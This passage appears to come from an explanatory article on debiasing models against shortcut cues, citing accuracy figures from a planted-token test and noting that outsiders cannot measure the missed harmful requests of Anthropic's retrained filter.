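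If ordinary texts contain the same shortcut as the training data, a model that stops using it should lose some accuracy on them, so a small loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become worse at reading. In Clark and colleagues' test with the planted token, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.3% on texts where the token was still informative. That was above the 78.9% of a model that had never been able to use the token.

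More seriously, reducing one kind of error can increase another. Training on edited inference examples made models worse at handling negation, and the combined predictions sometimes led a model to treat a merely uninformative token as evidence against a label. Developers who measure only the error they set out to fix won't notice the increase. Outsiders can't rule out such an increase in Anthropic's retrained filter, because they don't know how many harmful requests each version misses.
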